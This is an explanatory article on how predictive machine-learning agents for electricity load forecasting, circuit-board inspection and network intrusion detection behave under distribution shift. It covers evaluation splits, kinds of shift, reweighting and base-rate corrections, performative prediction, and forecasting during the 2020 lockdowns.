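# Predictive AI agents under distribution shift: forecasting, quality inspection and security monitoring

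## Supervised prediction and its reliance on the past

A predictive agent combines a model trained on past data with a rule that turns the model's output into an action, such as placing an order, rejecting a product or raising an alarm. Electricity companies use predictive agents to plan for tomorrow's demand, factories use them to catch defective products, and security teams use them to find intruders in computer networks. A distribution shift occurs when the probabilities that govern new data differ from those that governed the training data, and it usually increases the model's error. How well a model's accuracy on old data carries over to new data depends on how the model learns and how its developers test it.

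### Three running cases

Electricity is hard to store, so power stations have to produce roughly what customers consume at each moment. The stations differ in cost and in how long they take to start, as POWER's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Develop Electricity Load Forecasts* explains, so someone has to use a forecast of the load, meaning total demand, to choose today which ones will run tomorrow. The American grid operator PJM (2020) described an hourly routine that collects the inputs, which are new load measurements, weather measurements and forecasts, and estimates of the output of customers' own solar panels. The outcome is the load that customers actually draw in each hour of the next day, the model's score is its estimate of that load in megawatts, and the action is the schedule of generators. Wang and Wu (2017), in *Improving economic values of day-ahead load forecasts to real-time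 power system operations*, warn that a bad estimate can make the schedule expensive or force the operator to cut customers off.

The factory case comes from *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025), which describes work on circuit boards at Siemens. A camera system photographs the solder joints, turns each image into measurements such as displacement and rotation, and rejects any board with measurements outside set limits. It rejects many good boards, which people then have to inspect. To reduce this work, a learned model is placed between the camera and the inspectors. Its input is the measurements, the outcome it predicts is whether the joint is really defective, and its score is the estimated likelihood of a defect. Depending on the score, the board goes to a human inspector or continues down the line.

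A network detector works on flows, which summarize the traffic between two computers using details such as packet sizes, timing and technical flags. The outcome is whether the flow belongs to an attack, and the score measures how suspicious it looks. Campos (2026) explains in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that some systems respond to a high score only by alerting an administrator, while others block the traffic themselves.

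### Learning as minimising average loss

In supervised learning, the training history consists of past inputs paired with their known outcomes. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, sets out the standard formulation. Write $X_i$ for the input of the $i$-th past case and $Y_i$ for its outcome. A prediction rule $h$ turns an input into a prediction, and a loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake: the gap in megawatts for a load forecast, say, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training looks for a rule with a low average loss over the $n$ past cases:

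$$\hat{L}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(X_i), Y_i)$$

The user cares about the expected loss on new cases, $L(h) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)]$, which nobody can compute because the probability distribution that generates the cases is unknown. Training therefore minimises the average loss on the training examples instead. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) calls this empirical risk minimisation.

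Under the right conditions the substitution comes with a guarantee. Suppose the developer chooses among $M$ candidate rules, every loss lies between 0 and 1, and the $n$ cases are independent. Then, for any margin $\varepsilon$,

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\text{some } h \text{ has } L(h) \geq \hat{L}(h) + \varepsilon\right) \leq M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 100 candidate rules and 10,000 past cases, there is less than a 4% chance that any rule's true error exceeds its measured error by two percentage points or more.

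But $L(h)$ is an average over the distribution that produced the training history, so the guarantee covers tomorrow's load only if tomorrow also follows that distribution. More data doesn't remove this condition. Ten million flows from last year give a very precise estimate of a detector's error on last year's kind of traffic, but they put no limit on its error on another kind. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) asks why data from one distribution should tell anyone how to predict under a different one. In general there is no reason it should. If the measurements that used to indicate a sound joint came to indicate a cracked one, a rule with a perfect record would be wrong every time. Real changes are rarely this extreme, and some kinds do much less damage than others, but that depends on the particular change and is not guaranteed by the mathematics.

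The independence condition is also doubtful. The load at three o'clock is close to the load at two o'clock, and one attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, so 10,000 records may hold far less information than 10,000 separate events.

### Two kinds of error

An average loss also hides what sort of mistakes the model makes. A yes-or-no agent can raise an alarm or reject a product where nothing was wrong, which is a false positive, or it can miss a real attack or defect, which is a false negative. Suppose that an inspection agent examines 10,000 solder joints, 100 of them defective, and rejects every joint whose score lies above some threshold. The counts here are invented:

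| | Agent rejects | Agent passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Sound | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of defective joints that the agent flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of sound joints that it flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged joints that are defective, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. Precision is much lower than the detection rate because the base rate, the share of all examined joints that are defective, is only 1%. Sound joints are so much more common that the 5% flagged by mistake amount to 495, compared with 90 correctly flagged defects.

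Plain accuracy is close to useless here, because an agent that passed every joint without looking would be right 99% of the time, while the agent in the table is right 95% of the time. The same thing happened when Pfab and Rothering compared five trained models with a dummy that always gave the most common answer. The dummy reached 99.2% accuracy and beat four of them.

Calibration and AUC both evaluate the model's scores. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the joints with a score of 0.2 turn out to be defective. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective joint scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. It measures how well the model ranks cases and does not depend on the threshold. If a change of camera raised every score by the same amount, AUC would stay the same, but false positives at a fixed threshold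 would increase.

A model that ranks defects well can therefore still fail in production. Pfab and Rothering wanted a model that missed at most 1% of defects and removed at least 40% of the false calls, which are good boards that the camera had rejected. Their best-ranking model could have removed over 92% of the false calls within the 1% limit if the threshold were chosen in hindsight. But production requires fixing the threshold beforehand, and under that condition the score that combined the two targets averaged 0.16, below the minimum of 0.4 needed for success.

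### Random and dated tests

Developers can't test a model on future data, so they hold back some of their past data for testing. They usually use a random split, training on most of the records and testing on the rest. In a dated split, they train on all records from before a certain date and test on later ones.

Shuffling is a problem because it gives the training and test data the same mixture of periods. Anything that changed between January and December appears in both in about equal proportions, so the test satisfies the same-distribution assumption by construction, whether or not future data will. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a random split as answering the question "can the model separate these classes". That is a fair question, but a buyer wants to know whether the model will still separate them next month.

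Pfab and Rothering ran both tests on the same models. They put the inspection records in order of time, used the first half for training and a random test, and cut the second half into five consecutive slices. Two models met both targets on the random test, on average over ten runs. On the later slices, one of them missed between 5% and 9% of defects and the other between 10% and 15%, while the limit was 1%. Both exceeded the limit from the first slice. Change over time may not explain all of the failure, because results on the random test already varied a lot from run to run and the method for setting the threshold was unstable. Still, a factory that trusted the random test would have let through at least five times as many defects as its limit allowed.

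The gap can also be small. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) compared the splits on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of five days of network traffic. Training on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and testing on the rest raised the false positive rate of three detectors from 1.0% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. False alarms rose by around half even though five days left little time for the traffic to change. Detection of known attacks barely changed for two of the detectors and fell from 99.9% to 96.2% for the third.

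When records come in bunches, shuffling can also inflate test scores. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) points out that it can put near-duplicates of the same episode into both the training and the test data, so a model can score well on records that closely match its training data. Campos tested for this by holding out whole attack campaigns instead of dates. On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best models detected 99.7% of attacks under a random split, while the best model under the campaign split detected 47%. Much of this drop came from bad data rather than near-duplicates, because the same kind of model detected 91% of attacks in unseen campaigns on a version of the dataset with corrected labels and flows.

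Results from a dated split also need careful interpretation, because they can show that a model fails on later data without showing why. Moczkodan and Ragab (2026), in *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, trained on the first 80% of CIC-IDS2017 and tested on the last 20%, and every model did about as badly as one that always gives the most common answer. The dataset's creators had scheduled different attacks on different days, so only 2 of the 13 classes of traffic appeared in the test period. Moczkodan and Ragab rightly treat the result as a consequence of this schedule, not a measure of the models. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar finding by Biswas on another dataset, where the collapse under a dated split came from attack families missing from the training data, not from gradual change in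 familiar ones.

### Three kinds of model

A supervised classifier, such as the circuit-board model or the network detectors above, learns from labelled examples of both harmless and harmful cases. It can be very good at telling apart the kinds of cases it was trained on, but someone has to label the examples, and it may well classify an attack unlike any of them as harmless.

A one-class detector learns from normal examples only and flags whatever looks different. It needs no examples of attacks or defects, which makes it attractive where these are rare or new. Campos notes that such detectors tend to flag rare but harmless behaviour, and may treat an intrusion as normal if the intruder was already active while the training data was being collected. The detector still relies on the same-distribution assumption for normal cases, so it can flag new office software as readily as an intruder.

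A newer option for forecasters is the time-series foundation model, which developers pretrain on many series and others then use on new ones without further training. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, tried four of them on day-ahead load in New England, in California and at an unnamed North American utility. They held out the last year of each dataset for testing. Given only past data, the foundation model Chronos-2 was off by 2.7% to 3.4% of the load on average without having trained on any of the three datasets. TimesNet, the best model trained from scratch on each dataset's own history, was off by 3.1% to 4.0%.

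That lead depended on the inputs, though. When the researchers supplied next-day values for inputs such as weather, with moderate noise added, TimesNet beat Chronos-2 on all three datasets, even after Chronos-2 had extra training on those datasets. Across 54 energy datasets, *FETS Benchmark* (2026) found that foundation models with access to such inputs did best overall.

A foundation model takes the recent history of a series as input each time it makes a forecast, so it can use last month's load without retraining. But it learned how to use that history from the older series in its pretraining. *$t_0$* (2026) reports that several foundation models made errors 2 to 2.6 times as large on electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria in 2024 as on demand in 2014. Outdated pretraining could explain the difference, but the comparison can't establish this, because demand in 2024 may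 have been harder for any model to forecast and some of the models may have been pretrained on the 2014 data. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) argues more generally that the usual before-and-after scores can't distinguish harder data from a model that has failed to adapt.

### From prediction to action

A predictive agent acts on its predictions by rule, so an error can have consequences before anyone has seen it, whereas a wrong number in a report does no harm until someone acts on it. For two days one April, a machine-learning model in Microsoft's Exchange Online email service flagged legitimate Adobe emails as spam because they resembled real spam, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*.

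Systems vary in whether a person can overrule a prediction before it takes effect. PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture* describes operators who have eight load models and know that some do better in extreme weather or on holidays. These operators can overrule an implausible forecast. The circuit-board model passes boards without human review, which is why it was installed. A network detector leaves the decision to a person if it only raises alerts, but not if it blocks traffic automatically.

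A predictive agent turns a fixed type of input into a number, and a rule that people set in advance determines the action. It does not need a language model or the ability to write text, call software tools or plan its own next steps.

Acting on predictions also changes the data. Seldin gives the example of a model that predicts congestion on a network link. If engineers reroute traffic because of the prediction, the congestion does not occur, and the past data no longer describe the network. The problem is more awkward for the circuit-board model, whose labels came from inspectors who, before it was installed, examined every board that the camera rejected. Once the model starts passing boards without inspection, inspectors no longer label those boards, which are the ones where it might have missed a defect. Pfab and Rothering suggest still sending a random sample to the inspectors, which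 would use some of the labour that the model was supposed to save.

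## The kinds of distribution shift

A hot summer, a bad batch of solder and a new kind of network attack can all cause a distribution shift, but they harm a model's predictions in different ways and need different fixes. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the probability distribution changed and which part stayed the same. The type of shift determines whether a developer can correct the model with simple arithmetic, by retraining it on old data, or only by collecting new outcomes.

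### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the outcome. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination, and it factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

$P(x)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely each outcome is given the input. In the other factoring, $P(y)$ is the base rate of each outcome, and $P(x\mid y)$ describes the inputs that each outcome tends to produce.

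In a covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. A summer with more 35-degree days than usual is an example, if customers use as much electricity on a 35-degree day as before. In a label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. This happens in a factory when a worn machine cracks five times as many solder joints but the cracks look the same as before. In a concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, and not just because some outcomes have become more common. Suppose that only intruders used a certain remote-control program until the IT department adopted it for support calls. Network flows that used to indicate an attack are now mostly harmless.

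The condition about common outcomes is needed because label shift also changes $P(y\mid x)$. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which is much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than in normal times, although the disease produces the same symptoms. The paper also repeats a rule of thumb that covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the outcome, as weather causes demand for electricity, and label shift is when the outcome causes the input, as a crack causes a certain image or an attack causes certain traffic.

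Terms vary a lot between authors. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call any change in $P(y\mid x)$ "real drift" and a covariate shift "virtual drift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors use "concept shift" only for abrupt changes and "concept drift" for continuous ones. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines label shift as a change in $P(y)$ while $P(x)$ stays the same, which requires $P(y\mid x)$ to change too.

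Real shifts also occur together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) shows that any sequence of covariate and label shifts multiplies the old probability of each case by one factor that depends only on $x$ and another only on $y$. This result applies to a factory where a worn machine makes more defects in the same month that customers order more large boards.

An outcome absent from the training history fits none of the three definitions. A new type of attack had a base rate of zero in the old data, so there is no old $P(x\mid y)$ to preserve. A yes-or-no label can hide the problem, because the new attack still counts as an "attack" and the overall rate of attacks may not have changed. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* treats the appearance of new classes as covariate shift, but this is misleading, because covariate shift preserves the probability of each outcome given the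 input, and for a new class that probability was zero.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Label shift is the easiest kind to repair. Suppose that defects rise from 1% to 5% of parts, and that a calibrated model gives a part a score of 0.20. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the part is defective are the odds before anyone looks at it, multiplied by how much more often defective parts produce that input than sound parts do. Label shift leaves the multiplier alone, so only the starting odds need replacing. They were 1 to 99 and are now 5 to 95, so the odds in every score grow by a factor of

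$$\frac{5/95}{1/99} \approx 5.2$$

A score of 0.20 means odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 5.2 gives odds of 1.30, or a probability of about 0.57. If the factory rejects any part that is more likely defective than sound, an uncorrected agent would wrongly pass this part. Lowering the threshold on the old scores from 0.50 to 0.16 has the same effect as correcting every score.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, correct for new base rates with any number of outcomes. They multiply each outcome's probability by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescale the results to sum to one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the two-outcome version and notes that it concerns true probabilities, so a badly calibrated score stays wrong after the correction. The formula also can't be applied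 to a new type of defect, because it would divide by an old base rate of zero.

A factory seldom knows its new defect rate, but it can estimate the rate without inspecting more parts. Take the invented inspection agent from the previous section, which flags 90% of defective joints and 5% of sound ones. With 1% of joints defective, it rejects 5.85% of all joints. If it starts rejecting 9.25%, and the shift is a label shift, the new defect rate $\pi$ must satisfy

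$$0.90\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi) = 0.0925$$

which gives $\pi = 5\%$. Lipton and colleagues generalise this calculation to many classes and prove that the estimate converges to the truth as data accumulate. They require that every class appear in the training history and that the model be able to tell the classes apart. (If the agent flagged 5% of both defective and sound joints, the equation would have no use.)

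Saerens and colleagues prefer an iterative method. It starts from the old base rates, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. They trained a neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes and tested it where one class made up only 10% of cases. The method overestimated that share at 14.7%, but the correction still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share would have given 94.0%.

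In load forecasting, the target is a continuous number, so label shift changes a probability density rather than the proportions of classes. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes estimating such changes as comparatively underexplored.

### Reweighting the past

Under covariate shift, the right prediction for each input stays the same, but a model's average error can rise. Suppose a load model is off by 2% on mild days and 6% on hot days. If 10% of the days in the training history were hot, its average error was 2.4%. In a summer when half the days are hot, its average error is 4%, although neither the model nor the customers have changed.

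Importance weighting estimates the new average from old data by counting each past case in proportion to how much more common its input has become:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell(h(x),y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y)\right]$$

The identity holds because $P_{\text{old}}(x)$ cancels and $P(y\mid x)$ is the same on both sides. In the example, each hot day gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and each mild day a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$, and the weighted average is 4%. A developer can also train on the weighted loss. If the model is too simple to fit every kind of day, this makes it fit the hot days better. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed this training method in 2000 (Kimura and Hino, 2024, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*).

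The method has trouble when the training history contains only a few relevant cases. If 3 of 1,000 past days were above 38 degrees but a tenth of future days will be, each of those three days gets a weight of about 33, and together they make up a tenth of the training objective. Anything else unusual about those days, such as a public holiday or a broken meter, gets the same weight. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a predictor can become overly sensitive to a single data point. Kimura and Hino describe a partial remedy in which the weights are raised to a power between 0 and 1. This makes the result more stable but biases it toward the past.

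Weighting may also do little for large neural networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights had a strong effect early in training, but that after enough training the results were mostly indistinguishable from those without weights, even at weight ratios as high as 256 to 1. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and reached the same conclusion. A likely reason is that a network flexible enough to fit every training example can fit the heavily weighted ones without fitting the others less well. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect in the 2018 experiments.

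Weighting fails for inputs that have no examples in the training history, because their old probability is zero and the weight is undefined. If a fifth of next year's traffic comes from a protocol that the network has never used, a weighted average over last year's traffic covers only the other four fifths. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted loss is then always lower than the true loss, so the method overestimates how well the model will perform.

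They illustrate this with points spread over four squares, where the training data cover only the two on the left. In one arrangement of the classes, the boundary learned on the left happens to continue correctly to the right, so weighting works, but in another it doesn't and weighting fails. The training data don't show which arrangement holds. Their own method succeeds in both, but it needs labelled examples from the new squares. One per square is enough in this toy problem, though a real product line would surely need more.

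### Speed and cause

The three definitions compare two distributions but don't describe how one changed into the other. Khan and Sadaoui distinguish sudden change, such as an equipment failure, from gradual change, such as machine wear, and recurring change, such as the return of winter. Any of these patterns can occur with any of the three kinds of shift. A heat wave is a sudden covariate shift, and the slow spread of rooftop solar panels is a gradual concept shift for a load model that has no data on them. Speed matters mainly because it limits how many new outcomes a developer can collect before the model's errors cause harm. Recurring change is the easiest to handle, because several years of training data already include several winters.

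The cause of a shift also matters. Weather doesn't respond to a load forecast, but an intruder may disguise network traffic because a detector flags it, so the change targets the model's weak points. The agent can also cause a shift, as when engineers reroute traffic because of its congestion forecast.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence what they predict. In its example, a bank estimates that a customer has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The congestion forecast instead makes the congestion it predicts less likely.

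Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution of ordinary supervised learning with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that results when an organisation uses the model with parameters $\theta$. They call the expected loss of a model on the data that it brings about its performative risk:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here $z$ is an input together with its outcome. An organisation that retrains its model on recent data fits each new model to the distribution that the previous one produced. If this process settles, the result is a performatively stable model, which is the best fit to the data it causes but need not be the model with the lowest performative risk.

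A biased coin illustrates the difference. The input $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the model assigns heads a probability of $\tfrac12+\theta x$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Suppose $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$ and $x=+1$. A model trained on data from before any model existed predicts 70%. Once that model is in use, the true probability becomes 74%. Retraining on the new data raises the prediction to 74%, which raises the true probability to 74.8%. Further retraining moves both toward 75%, where they are equal.

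The model with the lowest performative risk, however, predicts an 83% chance of heads, while heads comes up only 77% of the time. It is less calibrated than the stable model, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more predictable. A bank's customers would have good reason to object to a model that reduced its error this way.

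Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and curves upward strongly enough to have one clear minimum, and if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to a broad class of models that update continuously. But retraining can also converge to a bad model, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which it converges to the one with the highest performative risk. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. A grid operator can't rely on this assumption because the weather and the economy keep changing too.

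The missing labels at the Siemens factory are a different problem, because a cracked joint is cracked whether or not the model passes it.

### Three hard cases

A new camera on the inspection line can cause a concept shift, although it looks like a covariate shift because the images change and the joints don't. Suppose the new camera reads every displacement 10 micrometres too high. A joint that measures 60 is then really at 50, so a measurement that used to indicate a defect may now indicate a sound joint. If instead the new images look like nothing in the training history, the old data contain no relation between those images and defects that could stay the same or change. Calling that a covariate shift is harmless, but reweighting won't fix it.

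Electricity load is lower on Saturdays at any given temperature because offices close. For a model whose only input is temperature, this is a concept shift that recurs every week. A model that also receives the day of the week can learn the Saturday pattern, because its training history includes many Saturdays. The kind of shift therefore depends on both the world and the model's inputs, and adding the right input can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift. It also depends on the period. The share of Saturdays hardly changes from year to year, so over whole years they cause no shift for the temperature-only model.

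A new product line can cause all four kinds of shift at once. Its boards may mix familiar components in new proportions (covariate shift), fail more often while production is starting up (label shift), tolerate displacements that would ruin an older board (concept shift), and contain parts that fail in ways no older board could (a new outcome). Measuring how much of each shift is present requires labels for some of the new boards.

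### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

Labels usually arrive late or cost money, so it is tempting to watch the inputs alone. Suppose that the invented inspection agent has a single input, whether a joint is displaced, and rejects every displaced joint. It used to reject 585 of every 10,000 joints and now rejects 925. At least three explanations fit:

| What happened, per 10,000 joints | Rejected | False positives | Missed defects |
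|---|---|---|---|
| Training history | 585 | 495 | 10 |
| Covariate shift: displaced joints are more common, and as likely to be defective as before | 925 | 783 | 10 |
| Label shift: 5% of joints are now defective | 925 | 475 | 50 |
| Covariate shift with concept shift: in addition, bad solder cracks 5% of the joints that are not displaced | 925 | 783 | 454 |

The plain covariate shift requires some extra inspection but lets no more defects through than before. With the bad solder, 45 times as many defects reach customers. The inputs are identical in both cases, so the model's scores are too. Any monitoring method that uses only the training history and the new inputs must therefore produce the same result in both cases. More of this data would make the estimate of 925 more precise but would not help estimate the values in the last column.

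Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this in general in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if we know the old distribution and the new $P(x)$ exactly, we can calculate an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only under assumptions strong enough to determine the new $P(y\mid x)$. Covariate shift is a sufficient assumption if the old data cover the new inputs, and label shift is sufficient if they cover the new classes, but the two assumptions give different answers from the same data.

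If only $P(y\mid x)$ changes, input monitoring cannot detect the shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated such shifts in two domains, and its label-free measures did not change in any period.

Inputs can also change substantially without hurting a model's performance. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) divided a set of card transactions by date and found that between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had changed significantly in each later period. Yet a fraud classifier trained on the earliest data showed no significant loss of performance. Ozechi concludes that there was no concept shift, citing as further evidence that a classifier trained to tell old transactions from new ones did no better when it also received the fraud labels. This second test is weak because only 3% to 4% of the transactions were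 fraudulent, so the labels could hardly have improved overall accuracy. Both the performance comparison and the second test also required fraud labels.

A few labels can help distinguish these shifts. If inspectors in the invented factory checked a random 200 of the joints that the agent passes, they would expect to find about ten defects with the bad solder, one under the label shift, and most likely none under the plain covariate shift.

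## Forecasts after a sudden break with the past

A structural break is a sudden and lasting change in the process that generates the data. It usually causes a concept shift. Whether a change counts as lasting depends on the period being forecast. A two-month change is lasting for someone forecasting tomorrow's load, but temporary for someone forecasting all of next year.

### How the error arises

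Most load models use the calendar, the weather and recent load. Suppose that load at 8 p.m. on a normal day is 60 gigawatts (GW), and that a lockdown cuts it to 51. An invented model computes its forecast as

$$0.2 \times 60 + 0.5 \times (\text{load yesterday}) + 0.3 \times (\text{load a week ago})$$

where the 60 is the normal load for that date and temperature. The weather stays constant and weekends don't exist in this example. All numbers are in GW:

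| Day | Yesterday | A week ago | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 of lockdown | 60 | 60 | 60.0 | 51 | +9.0 |
| Days 2 to 7 | 51 | 60 | 55.5 | 51 | +4.5 |
| Day 8 onward | 51 | 51 | 52.8 | 51 | +1.8 |
| First day after lockdown | 51 | 51 | 52.8 | 60 | −7.2 |

On the first day of the lockdown, every input describes conditions before it. The recent values then lower the forecast, but it never falls to 51 because a fifth of it still comes from what was normal for that date and temperature before the lockdown. When the lockdown ends, the recent values that had been improving the forecast make it too low.

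Ordinary retraining would do little at first. If the training history covers four years, one month of lockdown makes up only about 2% of the data.

The weekly cycle makes the forecast worse. A real model learns that load jumps between Sunday and Monday, when offices reopen. In a lockdown the offices stay closed, so the model predicts a jump that doesn't happen.

### What happened to operators' forecasts in 2020

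The lockdowns of 2020 tested all this, since no load model had been trained on anything like them. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compares Boston's load on 20 March 2019 and 20 March 2020, two weekdays with similar weather. The load curve had two pronounced peaks in 2019 but was fairly flat in 2020, with one small peak in the early evening. A model given only the date and the weather would have forecast nearly the same curve for both days.

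They also looked at the day-ahead forecasts that grid operators had published for randomly selected days in April of each year:

| | April 2019 | April 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.51% too low | 2.49% too high | 6.0 points upward |
| California | 1.28% too high | 5.39% too high | 4.1 points upward |

California's average error roughly quadrupled. Germany's shrank, which doesn't fit the paper's description of the 2020 errors as significantly larger in both places. Forecasts in both places shifted upward relative to actual load, and Germany's shifted further. Germany's average error shrank only because its 2019 forecasts had been too low. Since these are averages over a sample of days, large overestimates and underestimates may also have cancelled out.

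By that April, most Germans and Californians had been at home for over a month, and the operators had already adjusted their forecasts by hand. The table shows the errors that remained after those adjustments. One common fix was to treat every day as a weekend day, which Chen and colleagues considered far from sufficient.

Chen and colleagues' own remedy was to add the daily figures that Apple and Google had begun publishing on how much people were driving and using public transport. In Boston, these figures fell at the same time as the load. Because the figures covered only part of 2020, the researchers trained one neural network on several regions together, so that its forecasts for each region could draw on data from the others' lockdowns and reopenings. In their simulations, this could beat conventional methods by more than a factor of three. In the terms of the previous section, they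 tried to turn a concept shift into a covariate shift by adding the input that explained it. This approach works only if such an input exists and someone can identify it.

### Updating the French model

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) started from the type of model that EDF, the main French electricity provider, uses as its lead forecasting tool, and added no new input. This generalised additive model draws a separate curve for the effect of each input and adds the effects up. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019 and gave it observed temperatures instead of forecast ones, so its errors don't include weather forecast errors. It was off by an average of 1.39% of the load before the lockdown and 4.83% in the first month of lockdown.

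To adapt it, they kept the curves fixed and multiplied each one by a coefficient that could change over time. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that nobody observes directly, updated these coefficients after each new measurement. With a single coefficient $\theta$ that simply stands for the level of load, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + K\,(y-\hat{y}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+\sigma^2}$$

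Here $y$ is the actual load, $\hat{y}$ the forecast, $\sigma^2$ the variance of ordinary noise, and $P$ the variance of the current estimate of $\theta$. The fraction $K$ determines how much each error changes the coefficient.

If the method assumes that $\theta$ is constant, $P$ shrinks as data accumulate, so a long stable period makes the filter slow to adapt to a sudden change. After about 100 stable days, $K$ is about 1%, so a 9 GW error on the first day of lockdown moves the level by only 0.09 GW.

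Obst and colleagues fixed this by raising $P$ sharply, once, at the start of the lockdown. In the one-coefficient example, adding $\sigma^2$ to $P$ raises $K$ to about a half, so the same 9 GW error moves the level by 4.5 GW. The larger $P$ allows for the old coefficients being badly wrong in either direction, so the method would work equally well for a sudden rise.

| Average error | 1 Sept. to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
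|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Filter with constant coefficients | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| The same, with the break date | 1.38% | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Filter with drifting coefficients | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same, with the break date | 1.26% | 2.73% | 1.62% |

The filter with constant coefficients was hardly better than no filter at all unless it was given the date of the lockdown, which cut the error in the first month by more than 40%. A filter that always allows for some drift did better than the constant one when neither had the date, but it still benefited from having it. An operator would have known this date at the time because governments announce lockdowns, but many other breaks come without an announcement.

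Even a fast filter needs some data from after the break, and on the first day there is none. Italy had locked down a week before France, so the researchers built a similar model of Italian load, adjusted it to the Italian data from late February onward, and recorded how its coefficients changed. They scaled these changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French model's coefficients. Over 16 and 17 March, the resulting model had a root mean squared error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the best Kalman filter and 3,005 for the original model.

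The advantage lasted only a few days, because Italian consumption recovered faster than French consumption. From mid-April, the corrections borrowed from Italy gave an average error of 6.09%, almost twice that of the original model. Further adjustment on French data reduced the error to 1.72%. Forecasters needed French data to tell when to stop using the Italian corrections.

The most accurate method in the first month was a combination of a dozen forecasts, weighted by recent performance. One of these forecasts came from the original model with every day labelled a Saturday. Its own error that month was 6.09%, but it was too low where most of the others were too high, and including it cut the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. That is still about twice the combination's error before the lockdown.

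### A temporary drop carried forward

These methods can correct themselves because a grid operator learns each day's actual load soon afterwards. Someone who forecasts a whole year at once has to assume in advance how long a change will last.

Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, forecast hourly load up to 52 weeks ahead for 24 European countries, using data from 2015 to early 2024. Their model includes a level that follows slow changes in demand caused by the economy, population or fuel prices. When forecasting, it holds the last estimated level constant for the whole year, which is sensible for economic changes because they often persist.

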